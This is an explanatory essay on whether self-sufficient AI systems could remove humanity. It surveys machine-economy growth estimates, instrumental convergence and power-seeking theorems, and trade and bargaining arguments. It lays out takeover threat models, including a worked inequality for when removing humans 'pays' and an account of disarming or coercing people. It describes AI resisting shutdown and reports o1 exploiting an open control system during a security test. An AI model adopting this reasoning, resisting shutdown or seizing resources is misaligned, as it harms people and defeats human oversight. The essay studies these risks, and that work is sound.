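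When this economy is growing fastest, making robots accounts for only 1.4% of output and data centres for 0.5%, compared with about 20% for construction and 17% for machinery. To reproduce itself, the economy mostly has to copy building sites, machine shops and metalworks.

Today's economy has the wrong mix of industries, so the first doubling would take longer. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder measures the economy's size by its energy output, because everything needs energy and power stations are slow to build. If plants kept their current operating hours, energy output would take about four years to double and about two more to double again. The model has around 20 million robots by the fourth year, broadly in line with Epoch AI's production estimates.

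The calculation depends on these assumptions:

- **AI can already do all human work, mental and physical, at a competitive price.** Binder doesn't predict when this will happen, and he says current systems are not close.
- **Robots and computing are fairly cheap.** A robot body costs $30,000, and matching a human mind takes about as much computing as a middling estimate for the brain. Plausible estimates for the brain differ by a factor of 10,000. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the doubling time at present working hours would rise from 1.2 years to 2.1.
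- **Technology stands still.** Factories go on using the methods of 2017, apart from replacing their workers.
- **The economy makes everything it uses.** It has no foreign trade.

The argument depends mostly on the first assumption. Binder defends it by arguing that an AI able to do every remote job, including engineering and animation, would have the skills to control a robot. He thinks existing machinery is good enough because people have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since the 1940s. The light-bulb test in *Fiatlux* counts against that, because human operators couldn't get a humanoid up a ladder by remote control. Binder could reply that a workplace built for machines wouldn't need ladders. That is reasonable for new factories, but machines maintaining the present power grid would have to work on equipment built for human bodies.

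### Where the system could break down

Chips may be the hardest thing to scale up. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader argued that production of the most advanced chips might hold back everything else, because the industry is so complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chip factories are a small part of the equipment the economy needs, so it could build extra ones to make up for the delays. He admitted that his tables might hide a bottleneck inside a larger sector. This is a serious gap, because the average cost of electronics is a poor guide to how quickly anyone could double the supply of one specialised machine. Another reader suggested using older types of chip, which are easier to make in bulk. They would make computing more expensive, but judging by Binder's figures, the economy could probably bear a large increase.

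Chip factories also depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026), Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to get the factories running again, because thousands of specialists know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest by experiment. Her first point is convincing for chip factories, since AI companies want more chips than the industry can make, but less so for the thousands of obscure suppliers further up the chain, where automating each job is less profitable. Cotra expects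 general-purpose robots to take over those jobs.

Some tasks might resist automation for much longer than others. The economists Jones and Tonetti model an economy in which every task is essential, so total output is limited by some tasks even if the output of others is unlimited. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of people. This argument holds for growth, provided people can learn the remaining jobs. But it doesn't show that machines could sustain themselves, because an economy that still needed people for one task in 20 would break down if they died.

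This is why Lee can accept a great deal of automation and still doubt that machines will manage without people. He expects companies to use cheap specialised robots for 95% to 99% of a job and to hire people for the rest. A robot bolted to a factory floor needs somebody to bring it parts and fix it. These workers also have to be on site, so a mine in Chile that needs a person for 1% of the work still needs somebody there.

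Nobody knows how long the last tasks would continue to need human workers. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives a worked example in which machines take over mental work after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. The numbers are illustrative, not a forecast, but they show how machines could do nearly all mental work for decades and still need people for physical work. Davidson and Hadshar expect the same order, with a much shorter gap.

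On Binder's figures, energy would slow the system down but not stop it. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown about fourfold. Running everything on solar power with batteries, or on nuclear power, would lengthen the doubling time from about 11 months to around a year and a half. The doubling time on solar is probably longer, because the estimate allows for only four hours of battery storage, which Binder agreed was too little after a reader objected. The ultimate limit on energy is far away. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion robots using 100 watts each, as a human body does, or 10 trillion using the one kilowatt each that Binder assumes.

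*The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, raises a more general economic objection. In models of explosive growth, doubling the machines has to double the output. If output falls even slightly short of doubling each time, growth eventually fades. Binder's model allows for one cause of this, the increasing difficulty of extracting materials. If mines and wells needed ten times as much equipment for the same output, the doubling time would rise from about 11 months to just over two years. Growth would eventually slow, but a successor population wouldn't need endless growth. A few doublings could give it an industrial base several times the size of today's.

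Governments could also block this. Binder expects regulation to slow automation but thinks a complete halt would be very hard, because every country would have to agree and any that automated anyway would soon be far richer and better armed. (He also warns that governments with automated economies would no longer need their citizens.) His argument assumes that an automated economy could start almost anywhere. If only a few factories can make the chips, as the chip objection implies, a few governments could do much more to stop automation.

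The most basic objection is that Binder's tables record dollar values, which don't show whether a system is *closed*, the engineering term for one that makes every part it needs. An economy could produce plenty of machinery by value, yet a missing valve or chemical could still stop a factory. Treating the United States as an economy without trade makes this problem worse, because it means assuming that American industry could make everything the country now imports.

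Binder says the tables are detailed enough to track physical quantities closely, and points out that in 1945 Leontief used his to predict America's 1950 steel needs to within a couple of percentage points. But a good forecast of steel demand doesn't test closure, since people were there to deal with any shortages. Binder also checked the supply of important metals one by one. Copper was among the most worrying, though aluminium could replace it in most electrical uses.

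A better answer is that the world economy is already closed, in the sense that people somewhere on Earth make everything it uses. If machines could take over every human task in that economy, they would have a complete system, and we wouldn't need prices to establish that. But we can't tell from the calculation whether a smaller group of machines, cut off in one country or controlling only some industries, could make everything it needed.

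### Dependence as a brake on elimination

RAND, an American research organisation, examined in 2025 whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the three-person team, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They concluded that it would be very hard for an AI to cause extinction, but they couldn't rule it out. They considered only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try.

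Vermeer's team found that to cause human extinction, an AI would need four things: the aim of doing so, control of the physical systems involved, the ability to get human help and avoid discovery, and the ability to keep operating without human support. The last is necessary because society would collapse long before everyone was dead, and the AI would have to keep acting after that. The study dealt with deliberate attempts, so its conclusion doesn't cover a machine economy that crowds people out over decades as a side effect of its growth.

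Cotra reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. An AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself, so an AI that wanted to survive would have a reason to wait. An AI that didn't care about its own survival wouldn't have that reason, but RAND's point would still apply, because the AI would probably stop working before it had killed everyone. Neither argument rules out a failed attempt that kills a great many people.

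Dependence on human labour is also much less of an obstacle to takeover. Cotra thinks AI systems could gain lasting control by manipulating or coercing people, even while they still needed them for important physical work. Like Butler's machines, they would have a practical reason to keep some people alive and working, but no such reason to leave people in charge.

Machines' need for human labour would become a weaker restraint on replacing humanity well before they were fully self-sufficient. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to keep them going. If that number fell to a few thousand, willing or coerced helpers could be enough. They might not need much expertise, since an AI could instruct them through cameras and earpieces. Lee agrees that machines could reach something like this stage a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but thinks it would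 still take far more than thousands of people.

Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years, while Lee puts the chance of this within 20 years at less than 10%, with a median estimate of 50 years. Lee is sceptical because he has reported on delivery robots and self-driving cars, which worked well years before they became common. Cotra replies that AI companies will have unusually strong reasons to automate their own supply chain. She also thinks AI might skip ordinary robots by inventing tiny self-copying machines, which Lee thinks could take decades to develop.

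Lee's record of past delays is good evidence about how slowly machines spread, but he says a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would change his mind. Shipments in 2026 are rising that fast, though from a tiny base and with little sign so far that most of the robots do useful work. Cotra would rather track the number of people AI depends on. She wants somebody to map the whole supply chain, from mines to chip factories, and count the jobs that still need a human.

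## Why would a capable AI have a reason to remove humans?

An AI could have a reason to remove humans without feeling anything about them. The usual argument is that almost any goal requires resources and freedom from interference, and people occupy land, use energy and can interfere with a machine's plans. An AI that gave their survival no weight might therefore do better without them. Self-sufficiency alone wouldn't give it a reason to remove people, since it only takes away one motive for keeping them alive. The argument is strong for an AI that is indifferent to people, pursues large goals and has no serious rivals, but people mostly disagree about whether anyone will build one like that.

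### Goals and the means to reach them

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. In a talk about the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot will try to stop people from unplugging it, because it can't play chess when it is switched off. It will protect its goal, because it would play less chess if somebody changed that goal. It will also try to rewrite its own software, since better software would improve its play for the rest of its existence. More matter and energy would help it too, and its goal gives it no reason to avoid hurting people to get them.

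Omohundro doubted that simple safeguards would work. If designers gave the robot a revulsion against changing its own code, for instance, it might build a second machine to do the forbidden work.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this reasoning into two general claims in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The first, the *orthogonality thesis*, is that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake, and he used "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A superintelligence could therefore devote itself to counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

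Bostrom argued that a machine could be intelligent in his sense, superb at planning, without noticing that its goal was pointless or wrong. Even if there are moral facts that move everyone who fully understands them, the machine might lack whatever is required to understand them. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version of the thesis, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are physically possible. Neither argument establishes which goals are likely. Bostrom thought simple goals would be easier to build in than human ones, but that was before anyone had trained an AI on much of what people have written.

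His second claim, the *instrumental convergence thesis*, is that certain instrumental goals help with nearly every final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He listed staying in operation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. He disliked calling these "drives" because the word suggests an urge. He noted that people have no urge to fill in a tax return, although doing so helps most of them pursue their other goals.

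Together, the two claims explain how an AI with a harmless-sounding goal could become dangerous. Suppose its only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It might cooperate with people for years because they supply its electricity. The same goal would lead it to turn on them as soon as it expected to calculate more digits by destroying humanity than by cooperating, so its earlier good conduct would be very weak evidence that it was safe.

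Bostrom's argument has conditions that people often leave out. An agent that can't easily collect and use resources may find that more of them aren't worth the effort. The same may be true of an agent among others of similar power, though Bostrom admitted that nobody fully understood how rivals change the reasoning. His argument is strongest for a single AI that nobody can oppose.

### Three grounds for removing people

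Even an AI that wants resources might ignore people, as people ignore most sea life. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence, has given three reasons why an AI completely indifferent to people would kill them anyway.

One reason is that the places where people live contain matter and energy an AI could use. Soares argues that an AI could use both the Sun and the forests, as long as collecting the energy in living things took less energy than it yielded. He recalled, without checking, that burning the living things on a square metre of land releases about ten times the energy that area receives from sunlight in a day. At that rate, burning everything alive would put an AI only about ten days ahead. Soares thinks even a short head start could matter to an AI that planned to settle other galaxies, since the expansion of the universe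 is carrying them out of reach. Cities would probably be more useful than forests to an AI with plans closer to Earth, because they contain metal that people have already mined and refined.

Industry on a large enough scale would also make Earth unliveable. In Soares's example, an AI surrounds the Sun with solar collectors and Earth freezes. Waste heat could do similar harm much sooner. Humanity uses roughly 20 terawatts of power, and Earth absorbs about 120,000 from the Sun. If a machine economy ran on nuclear power, 12 to 13 doublings would bring its waste heat level with the sunlight Earth absorbs, and the planet would be too hot for people well before that. At one to three years per doubling, those doublings would take roughly 13 to 38 years. People could die this way without anyone deciding to kill them, if the machines kept expanding their industry on Earth instead of stopping or moving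 it into space.

The last reason is that people who have built one superintelligence could build another. Humans alone might not be able to threaten an AI, but a second AI with different goals could. Soares thinks it would probably be easier for the first AI to get rid of humans than to protect everything it builds from whatever they made next.

He presents this only as an explanation of why an AI with no concern at all for people would kill them, and he defends separately his view that AI systems are likely to be that indifferent. The first of the three reasons applies only if the AI pursues even small gains, and the second only if it has enormous industry. The third could apply as soon as an AI could manage without people, but it would no longer apply if people lost the means to build a rival.

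### When removal would pay

An inequality helps to show how these considerations fit together. It is only an illustration, and none of the writers above uses it. Suppose an AI is choosing between removing humans and leaving them as they are. Removal pays if

$$R + pL > C + V$$

where

- *R* is the resources the AI would gain,
- *p* is the chance that humans would otherwise interfere with its plans,
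- *L* is what it would lose if they did,
- *C* is the cost of removal, including the lost human labour and the risk that the attempt fails,
- *V* is what living humans are worth to the AI, whether as trading partners or because it has slight concern for them.

Soares's first two reasons belong to *R* and his third to *pL*. The numbers in the table are invented, and each unit is a thousandth of everything the AI aims to achieve.

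| Situation | R | p | L | C | V | R + pL | C + V | Does removal pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI needs human workers | 2 | 10% | 100 | 60 | 1 | 12 | 61 | No |
| The AI is self-sufficient | 2 | 10% | 100 | 4 | 1 | 12 | 5 | Yes |
| It has also disarmed humans | 2 | 0.1% | 100 | 4 | 1 | 2.1 | 5 | No |
| Disarmed humans are easier to remove | 2 | 0.1% | 100 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.1 | 1.5 | Yes |

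The first two rows put numbers on Bostrom's pi calculator example. The AI has the same goals and the same attitude to people in both rows, but in the second it no longer needs workers, so it loses 4 instead of 60 by removing people.

The third row shows that an AI worried about interference has an alternative to killing. If it took control of weapons and chip factories, humans would have little chance of stopping it or building a rival, and *p* would fall from 10% to 0.1%. People would survive but be sidelined. However, disarming them would also make them easier to remove. In the fourth row, *C* has fallen to 0.5, and removal is again the AI's better option because the resources are worth more to it than the people are.

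As an AI becomes more capable, humans threaten it less and become easier to remove, so *pL* and *C* both shrink. The decision then depends on how *R* compares with *V*. Even a tiny gain is reason enough to remove humans if they are worth nothing to the AI, but if they are worth a little, they survive wherever that worth exceeds the value of what they occupy.

The inequality assumes an AI that adds everything up on one scale and acts on the total, which people seldom do. It also fits deliberate killing better than killing by side effect. If an AI's industry overheats the planet, removing people takes no extra effort, because the construction that gains the AI resources also kills them. The important quantity is then how much the AI would have to give up to keep Earth habitable.

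### What the power-seeking theorem proves

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to prove part of what Omohundro and Bostrom had argued informally. They consider an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. A *reward function* lists the rewards, and an *optimal policy* is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible.

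For example, suppose a machine can either switch itself off for good or stay on and settle permanently in one of two rooms, and its reward depends only on which of these three endings it reaches. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the endings in six ways. Being off is best in two of them, and one of the rooms is best in the other four, so staying on is optimal twice as often. With nine rooms, staying on would be optimal in nine cases out of ten.

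Turner and colleagues prove a much more general version. Suppose two actions lead to separate regions, and one region contains a copy of every option in the other, and possibly more. Of all the ways to shuffle any set of rewards among the states, at least as many favour the region with more options as favour the other. Since being off usually means staying in one state forever, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid being turned off.

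They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here *R* is a reward function, not the resources in the earlier inequality. *V\** is the total reward an agent can collect from state *s* by acting optimally. The formula subtracts *R(s)*, the reward for the starting state, because the agent doesn't control where it starts. The symbol 𝔼 means an average over possible reward functions, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to later rewards. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

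If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

The theorem shows that, in these models, a machine's tendency to resist being switched off comes from the structure of its choices. Expecting such resistance therefore doesn't have to rest on a muddled comparison with humans. However, the theorem leaves three large gaps.

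First, the result is about optimal policies, and trained AI systems are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues left that problem to later work, and Turner has since come to see optimal policies as a misleading way to think about AI. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Tadepalli, narrows the gap by studying other ways of making decisions, including some that involve learning. Their argument depends on whether changing an agent's target easily changes what it does, which can be true even of an agent that settles for a good enough result.

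Second, most reward functions may be nothing like the ones developers use or the goals an AI learns in training. The theorem counts possible reward functions without weighting them by how likely training is to produce them.

Third, an agent can gain this kind of power without taking anything from anyone. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that farsighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

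In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues against using the number of states to predict what a machine will do. He imagines replacing the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the machine counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the small example, dividing "off" into 98 different dreams would make dreaming best in 98 cases out of 100. Thorstad argues that either Dreamland is an easy solution to the problem, or a sensible agent would treat all the dreams as much the same, in which case counting states was never a good guide to its behaviour.

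This is a serious objection to using the theorem as a forecast, but a weaker one to Omohundro's version, which doesn't rely on counting. A robot that wants to win real chess games has no use for Dreamland, no matter how many rooms Dreamland has, because it can't win any there.

### Would useful power lead to catastrophe?

Thorstad mainly objects that people conflate three claims. The weakest is that power would help most agents reach their goals. A stronger one is that most intelligent agents will pursue power. The strongest is that they will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control of its future. An argument for AI catastrophe needs the strongest claim, but Thorstad thinks the usual reasoning supports only the weakest. He points out that money would help him reach many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because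 he also cares about other people and the law.

In the inequality, the scruples Thorstad describes make *V* large. He objects that Bostrom leaves such values out of his argument and then concludes that nothing restrains the agent. Bostrom's defenders can reply that they are describing what happens if an AI lacks those values, and that nobody has yet solved the problem of instilling them. The question then becomes how badly training is likely to go wrong.

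Thorstad accepts that training will go somewhat wrong. One agent, rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, then collected keys and ignored the chests. But even an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned in some respect. Catastrophe requires an AI that gives far too little weight to avoiding human disempowerment, or wants something else so much that it outweighs everything else, and Thorstad says no known training failure comes close to that. He adds that many of the examples involve very simple systems.

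Thorstad also argues that language models understand what people mean. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to speed up the trials. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, and it refused on moral grounds.

That answer is weak evidence, because Omohundro's chess robot could understand that its owners wanted it to stop and still have no reason to obey. A chatbot's account of what it would do is also weaker evidence than its behavior when it has tools and a task.

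Thorstad has a better argument about how agents acquire their goals. He values helping an old woman across the street and strongly disvalues robbing her. Swapping the two values gives a possible person who prefers robbery, but Thorstad's upbringing made it very unlikely that he would be that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options would multiply the number of wicked value systems without making him more likely to have one. Similarly, training might make some goals very common in AI systems and others very rare, whatever their share of all possible goals.

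J. Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, doubts that wanting to keep its options open would give an AI a reason to remove humans. As Thorstad reports, Gallow accepts that superintelligent agents may tend to favour choices that preserve options. But removing humans would close off some options, because there would be fewer agents to interact with. Wanting to keep options open also differs from wanting to make each one as secure as possible. Gallow concludes that nobody can show AI would seek power in a worrying sense without assuming more about what it wants.

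Gallow has also complained that power is easy to define in a way that makes it useful by definition. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) looks for a version of the claim that power is useful that is true but not trivial. He treats power as the range of outcomes an agent can bring about and the probabilities it can give them. If one position allows everything that another does and something extra, an agent whose goals we know nothing about is more likely to choose the first. If the extra options extend the range in every direction, as a large sum of money might, the agent is almost certain to choose that position and will even accept some risk to reach it.

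Real choices are rarely so simple. Tarsney shows that no ranking of options by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose in every case. In a ten-outcome version of the example in his proof, one option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other option lets it raise one outcome's chance to 25%, with the rest sharing the remaining 75%.

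| Agent | Chance of a good outcome if it rules one out | Chance of a good outcome if it raises one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are good | 100% | 92% |
| Hard to please: one outcome is good | 11% | 25% |

Neither option gives more power in a sense that would suit both agents, so predicting what each agent will choose requires knowing something about its goals.

Tarsney makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome. Every agent of the kind he studies would do at least as well with absolute power as without it, and near-absolute power would be almost as attractive. An AI with a good chance of getting that far would therefore be tempted to try, unless it already expected to do very well or the attempt required a great sacrifice. In a crowded world, where even the strongest agent can't hope for such power and trying is dangerous, we can predict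 little about what an AI will do from the usefulness of power. A population of successor machines might have near-absolute power within reach if they worked together as one agent, but if they had different goals, each would have to contend with the others.

Seeking power need not mean taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each happy to go along with whatever anyone suggests, so each has complete power over the toppings. Parties compete for power only when they want different things and won't give way. Humans and an indifferent AI would probably compete in this way over land and energy, so the example offers little reassurance about those resources.

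Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have goals like those of his random agents, and he is unsure how hard it will be to give them better ones. But he points out that a 50% chance that the first superintelligence seeks power would be more than enough reason to worry. Thorstad would say that nobody has given good grounds for a figure like that. The theorems can't be used to work out how training affects an AI's goals, which is an empirical question.

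### Ambition, persistence and goals that stay small

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, and the psychologist Steven Pinker reject the assumption that an intelligent machine would want to dominate humans. Turner and colleagues cite both in connection with the view that fears of such machines come from imagining AI systems as people. Humans may want to dominate one another because of how they evolved, but a machine could be highly intelligent without that wish.

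Bostrom also warned against reading human motives into machines, and said an artificial mind need not care about reputation, rivals or even survival for its own sake. But the chess robot resists being switched off because it can't play chess when it is off, even though it has no wish to dominate anybody. An AI with no lust for power might therefore still have other reasons to take it.

A better hope is that AI systems will have limited goals, but even a limited goal might not limit the resources an AI uses. Bostrom thought an AI told to make 32 paperclips might not stop once it had made them. If using more resources had no downside for the AI, it could keep checking that it really had made 32, because each check would slightly raise its confidence. This depends on the AI trying to maximise the probability of success and having no better use for its effort. An AI that counted effort as a disadvantage,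 or that needed to be only 99% sure, would have a reason to leave the rest of the world alone.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute where Soares works, doubts that such easygoing systems will be the ones that matter. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), he imagines that OpenAI builds an AI that runs off into the woods with a small solar panel and bothers nobody. The company would call this a failure and build another. Companies want AI that can cure cancer, and an AI that gives up easily won't do it. Training systems on harder and harder problems selects for persistence.

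His real example is o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024. During a security test, its task was to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text, but a fault in the test had kept the software from starting. The model scanned the network, found a control system that somebody had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the software with a command to output the text. Nobody had trained it to do this specifically, but it had learned to notice errors and try other approaches, and it kept doing so when the obvious approach was unavailable.

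Yudkowsky also points to Stockfish, a chess program that fights for every pawn although it has no emotions. It would take extra work to build an equally strong program that let its opponent have a pawn or two.

The chess program Stockfish is a good answer to LeCun and Pinker because it shows that something can be relentless without a wish to dominate. It is a poor model for a machine that takes over the world, because its goal is limited to the chess game. It has never tried to get more computing power or to stop anyone from closing the program. Omohundro's robot is different because its goal concerns the world, and its plans can include preventing people from unplugging it. The model o1 went outside the expected route, but only to finish the task it had been set. Stockfish and o1 are evidence of persistence at a task, which is a different trait from an unlimited appetite for resources.

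Yudkowsky argues that training is more likely to produce goals that range over everything an AI knows about than goals limited in space, time and effort, because those limits require extra machinery. If training leaves an AI with a hundred strange goals, more energy would probably always help it achieve at least one of them a little better. Even an AI that prefers to minimize its own effort might not stay harmless, because the easiest way to get something done could be to build another AI without that preference.

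Yudkowsky offers little evidence for his most important claim, the one about simplicity. His commercial argument also applies to dangerous AIs. A company that would scrap an AI for hiding in the woods would have at least as much reason to scrap one that seized a power station, provided it found out in time and could still switch the AI off.

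## Would humans be useful enough to trade or bargain with?

Humans would be very useful to machines that still needed human labour, and might stay somewhat useful for years after that. But usefulness protects people only while they are worth more to the machines than the land and energy they use, and that probably wouldn't last once machines could do every job. Humans might instead bargain for their safety, since a war would harm both sides. But the machines would be growing stronger, and it is hard to see who could make them keep promises they made while they were weak.

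### Trading with something better at everything

People who expect trade to keep the peace usually appeal to comparative advantage. A short online essay, *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, illustrates it with a person and an AI who can each make hamburgers and cat videos, though the AI needs far less energy for both.

| | Energy the person needs | Energy the AI needs |
|---|---|---|
| One hamburger | 10,000 joules | 5 joules |
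| One cat video | 10,000 joules | 20 joules |

The AI uses 20 joules to make a video, which is enough energy to make four hamburgers. The person could make only one hamburger with the energy they use to make a video. If the person trades a video for two of the AI's hamburgers, both save energy. The person gets two hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20.

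Trade can benefit both sides however good the AI becomes, provided its lead is bigger in one good than in the other. But this assumes that both sides continue to exist and keep their property. If the AI took the person's energy, it could make 500 videos with the 10,000 joules the person uses to make one. Suppose the person can make 100 videos a day and the world will last one day. The essay suggests that the AI would then attack even with one chance in 50,000 of success. That figure ignores the trade the AI would lose. Buying 100 videos saves the AI 1,000 joules, enough to make 50 videos, while seizing the energy would let it make 50,000. It would therefore need about one chance in 1,000 for an attack to be worthwhile, so it would still attack at very low odds.

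A rough test, which none of the writers in this section uses, puts trade and seizure on the same scale. Take the resources that keep one human alive for a year. Suppose they yield *h* of whatever the machines want if the human works with them, and *m* if the machines use them directly. Suppose also that removing the human and converting the resources costs *c*. Trade beats replacement only if

$$h + c > m$$

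Even this is generous to humans, because *h* is everything the person produces, and the person will want to keep some of it. Also, *c* occurs only once, whereas *h* and *m* recur every year, so *c* matters less the further ahead the machines plan. In the example, *h* is one video and *m* is 500, so *c* would have to be more than 499 videos.

The size of *m* depends on what the machines are short of. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. If it is short of computer chips, it may hire people to look after its servers, even though it could do the work better, because steering a repair robot would use chips it needs for finding primes. It could pay them in energy or vaccine formulas. If it is short of energy instead, the same people would be a waste of energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would then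 have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. Solar panels on that much land might average roughly 20 kilowatts, enough to run 20 robots at the one kilowatt each that Binder assumes. At first, the machines could put their panels in a desert instead. But at the same yield, panels covering the whole Sahara would supply only four or five times the power humanity uses now. A solar-powered economy would outgrow that after little more than two doublings, and farmland would then become more attractive.

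### What happened to the horses

Horses are the closest historical example of workers completely replaced by machines. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the mid-1910s and about 3 million by 1960. Their numbers had grown for decades alongside the railways, which needed them to haul goods to and from stations. Then trucks and tractors took over the hauling, and owners bred fewer foals and sent many animals to slaughter.

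Comparative advantage never stopped applying to horses. The economic historian Gregory Clark has pointed out that there was always some wage at which they could have kept their jobs, but that wage became too low to pay for their feed. In the terms of the test, *h* had fallen below *m*, and *c* was close to zero because horses can't organise resistance.

Humans differ from horses mainly on that last point, since they own nearly everything, can learn new trades and would fight. The horses' case therefore shows that usefulness is worth little without property or power. Horse numbers have partly recovered since 1960, mostly because people enjoy riding. An AI might likewise keep humans because it cared about them slightly, rather than because they were useful.

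### Ants, bees and willing servants

People who doubt that an AI would trade with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2023) asked why not, given that ants could do plenty of valuable work, such as clearing pipes, mending cracks and chasing other insects off crops. She estimated that a million ants eat about $3 worth of food a day and could keep a small cafeteria's floor clean for $5, probably less than a human sweeper would charge. People couldn't get this work by force, because all they could take from ants is dirt and crumbs.

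Grace argues that people don't trade with ants because they can't tell ants what they want or that they would give something in return. Even the simplest deal, in which the ants leave the house and nobody kills them, would benefit both sides. Humans and AIs can talk to each other, so they don't face the obstacle that prevents trade with ants.

Grace is probably right that people would trade with ants if they could talk to them, but horses understood their drivers well enough and machines still replaced them. Ants would be worth hiring because they can get into places people can't, and people have no ant-sized robots. Grace concedes that humans may in time be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to us, though she expects people to keep some niche uses for a while. Employers also have to worry about sabotage, and if even a few human workers might wreck a chip factory, an AI might not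 want humans inside at any wage.

Bees are a better case for optimism. Beekeepers give them hives and treat their diseases, and nobody has yet built a machine that can pollinate an orchard as cheaply, so *h* still exceeds *m*. A much weaker species can evidently do well by being useful, even if it can't talk to the stronger one. But beekeepers also subdue the bees with smoke, replace their honey with sugar syrup, and kill queens that perform badly. The arrangement would also end if somebody invented a good mechanical pollinator, as it did for horses when somebody invented the tractor.

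In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'* (2026), the biophysicist Gregory Stock thinks humans already behave like an AI's ideal workforce. They build its data centres, expand its power supply and mine its rare earth minerals, often working late into the night and believing the work is their own idea. He doubts that a superintelligence would have reason to get rid of such cheap and willing servants.

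This is a fair description of the present, and it matches Cotra's point that today's AI systems would soon stop working without people. But horses were also benefiting from the railways at a similar stage. Stock himself suggests that an AI that tired of us could wait a century while people mass-produced robots and trained them to do everything humans do, and then dispose of us. By then people would have built their own replacements, so they would no longer have the usefulness his argument relies on.

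He also argues that AI would have little reason to compete for Earth, because machines work best in a cold vacuum and poorly around water. This is doubtful, because a vacuum is a good insulator and a computer in space can lose heat only by radiating it. Many data centres on Earth use water for cooling. Earth also has the existing mines and factories, which makes it the obvious place for a machine economy to start.

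The environmentalist James Lovelock thought humans and machines would both want to stop Earth overheating. In his book *Novacene*, he argued that neither could tolerate temperatures above about 50°C, according to Corey Powell's *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says*. Lovelock is best known for the Gaia hypothesis, the idea that living things regulate the planet and keep it habitable. Together, these ideas seem to imply that machines would need living things to keep Earth cool.

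Even if they did, plants and plankton do that work, and machines could keep the plankton without the people. It also isn't clear that machines need such a cool planet, since manufacturers rate much industrial electronics for 85°C. Powell reports that Lovelock suggested machines might instead cool Earth by covering large areas with mirrors, and might later replace green plants with silicon ones that generate electricity. Lovelock expected that organic life would probably die out eventually, and that the machines wouldn't grieve for humans.

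### A settlement instead of a war

Humans might survive without being useful if machines would lose enough by fighting them. Suppose humans and machines are competing for 100 units of resources, and the winner of a war would take everything. The machines have a 60% chance of winning, and each side would lose 10 units by fighting. On average, the machines can expect 60 − 10 = 50 units from a war and the humans 40 − 10 = 30. Any peaceful division that leaves humans with between 30 and 50 units is better for both sides than war.

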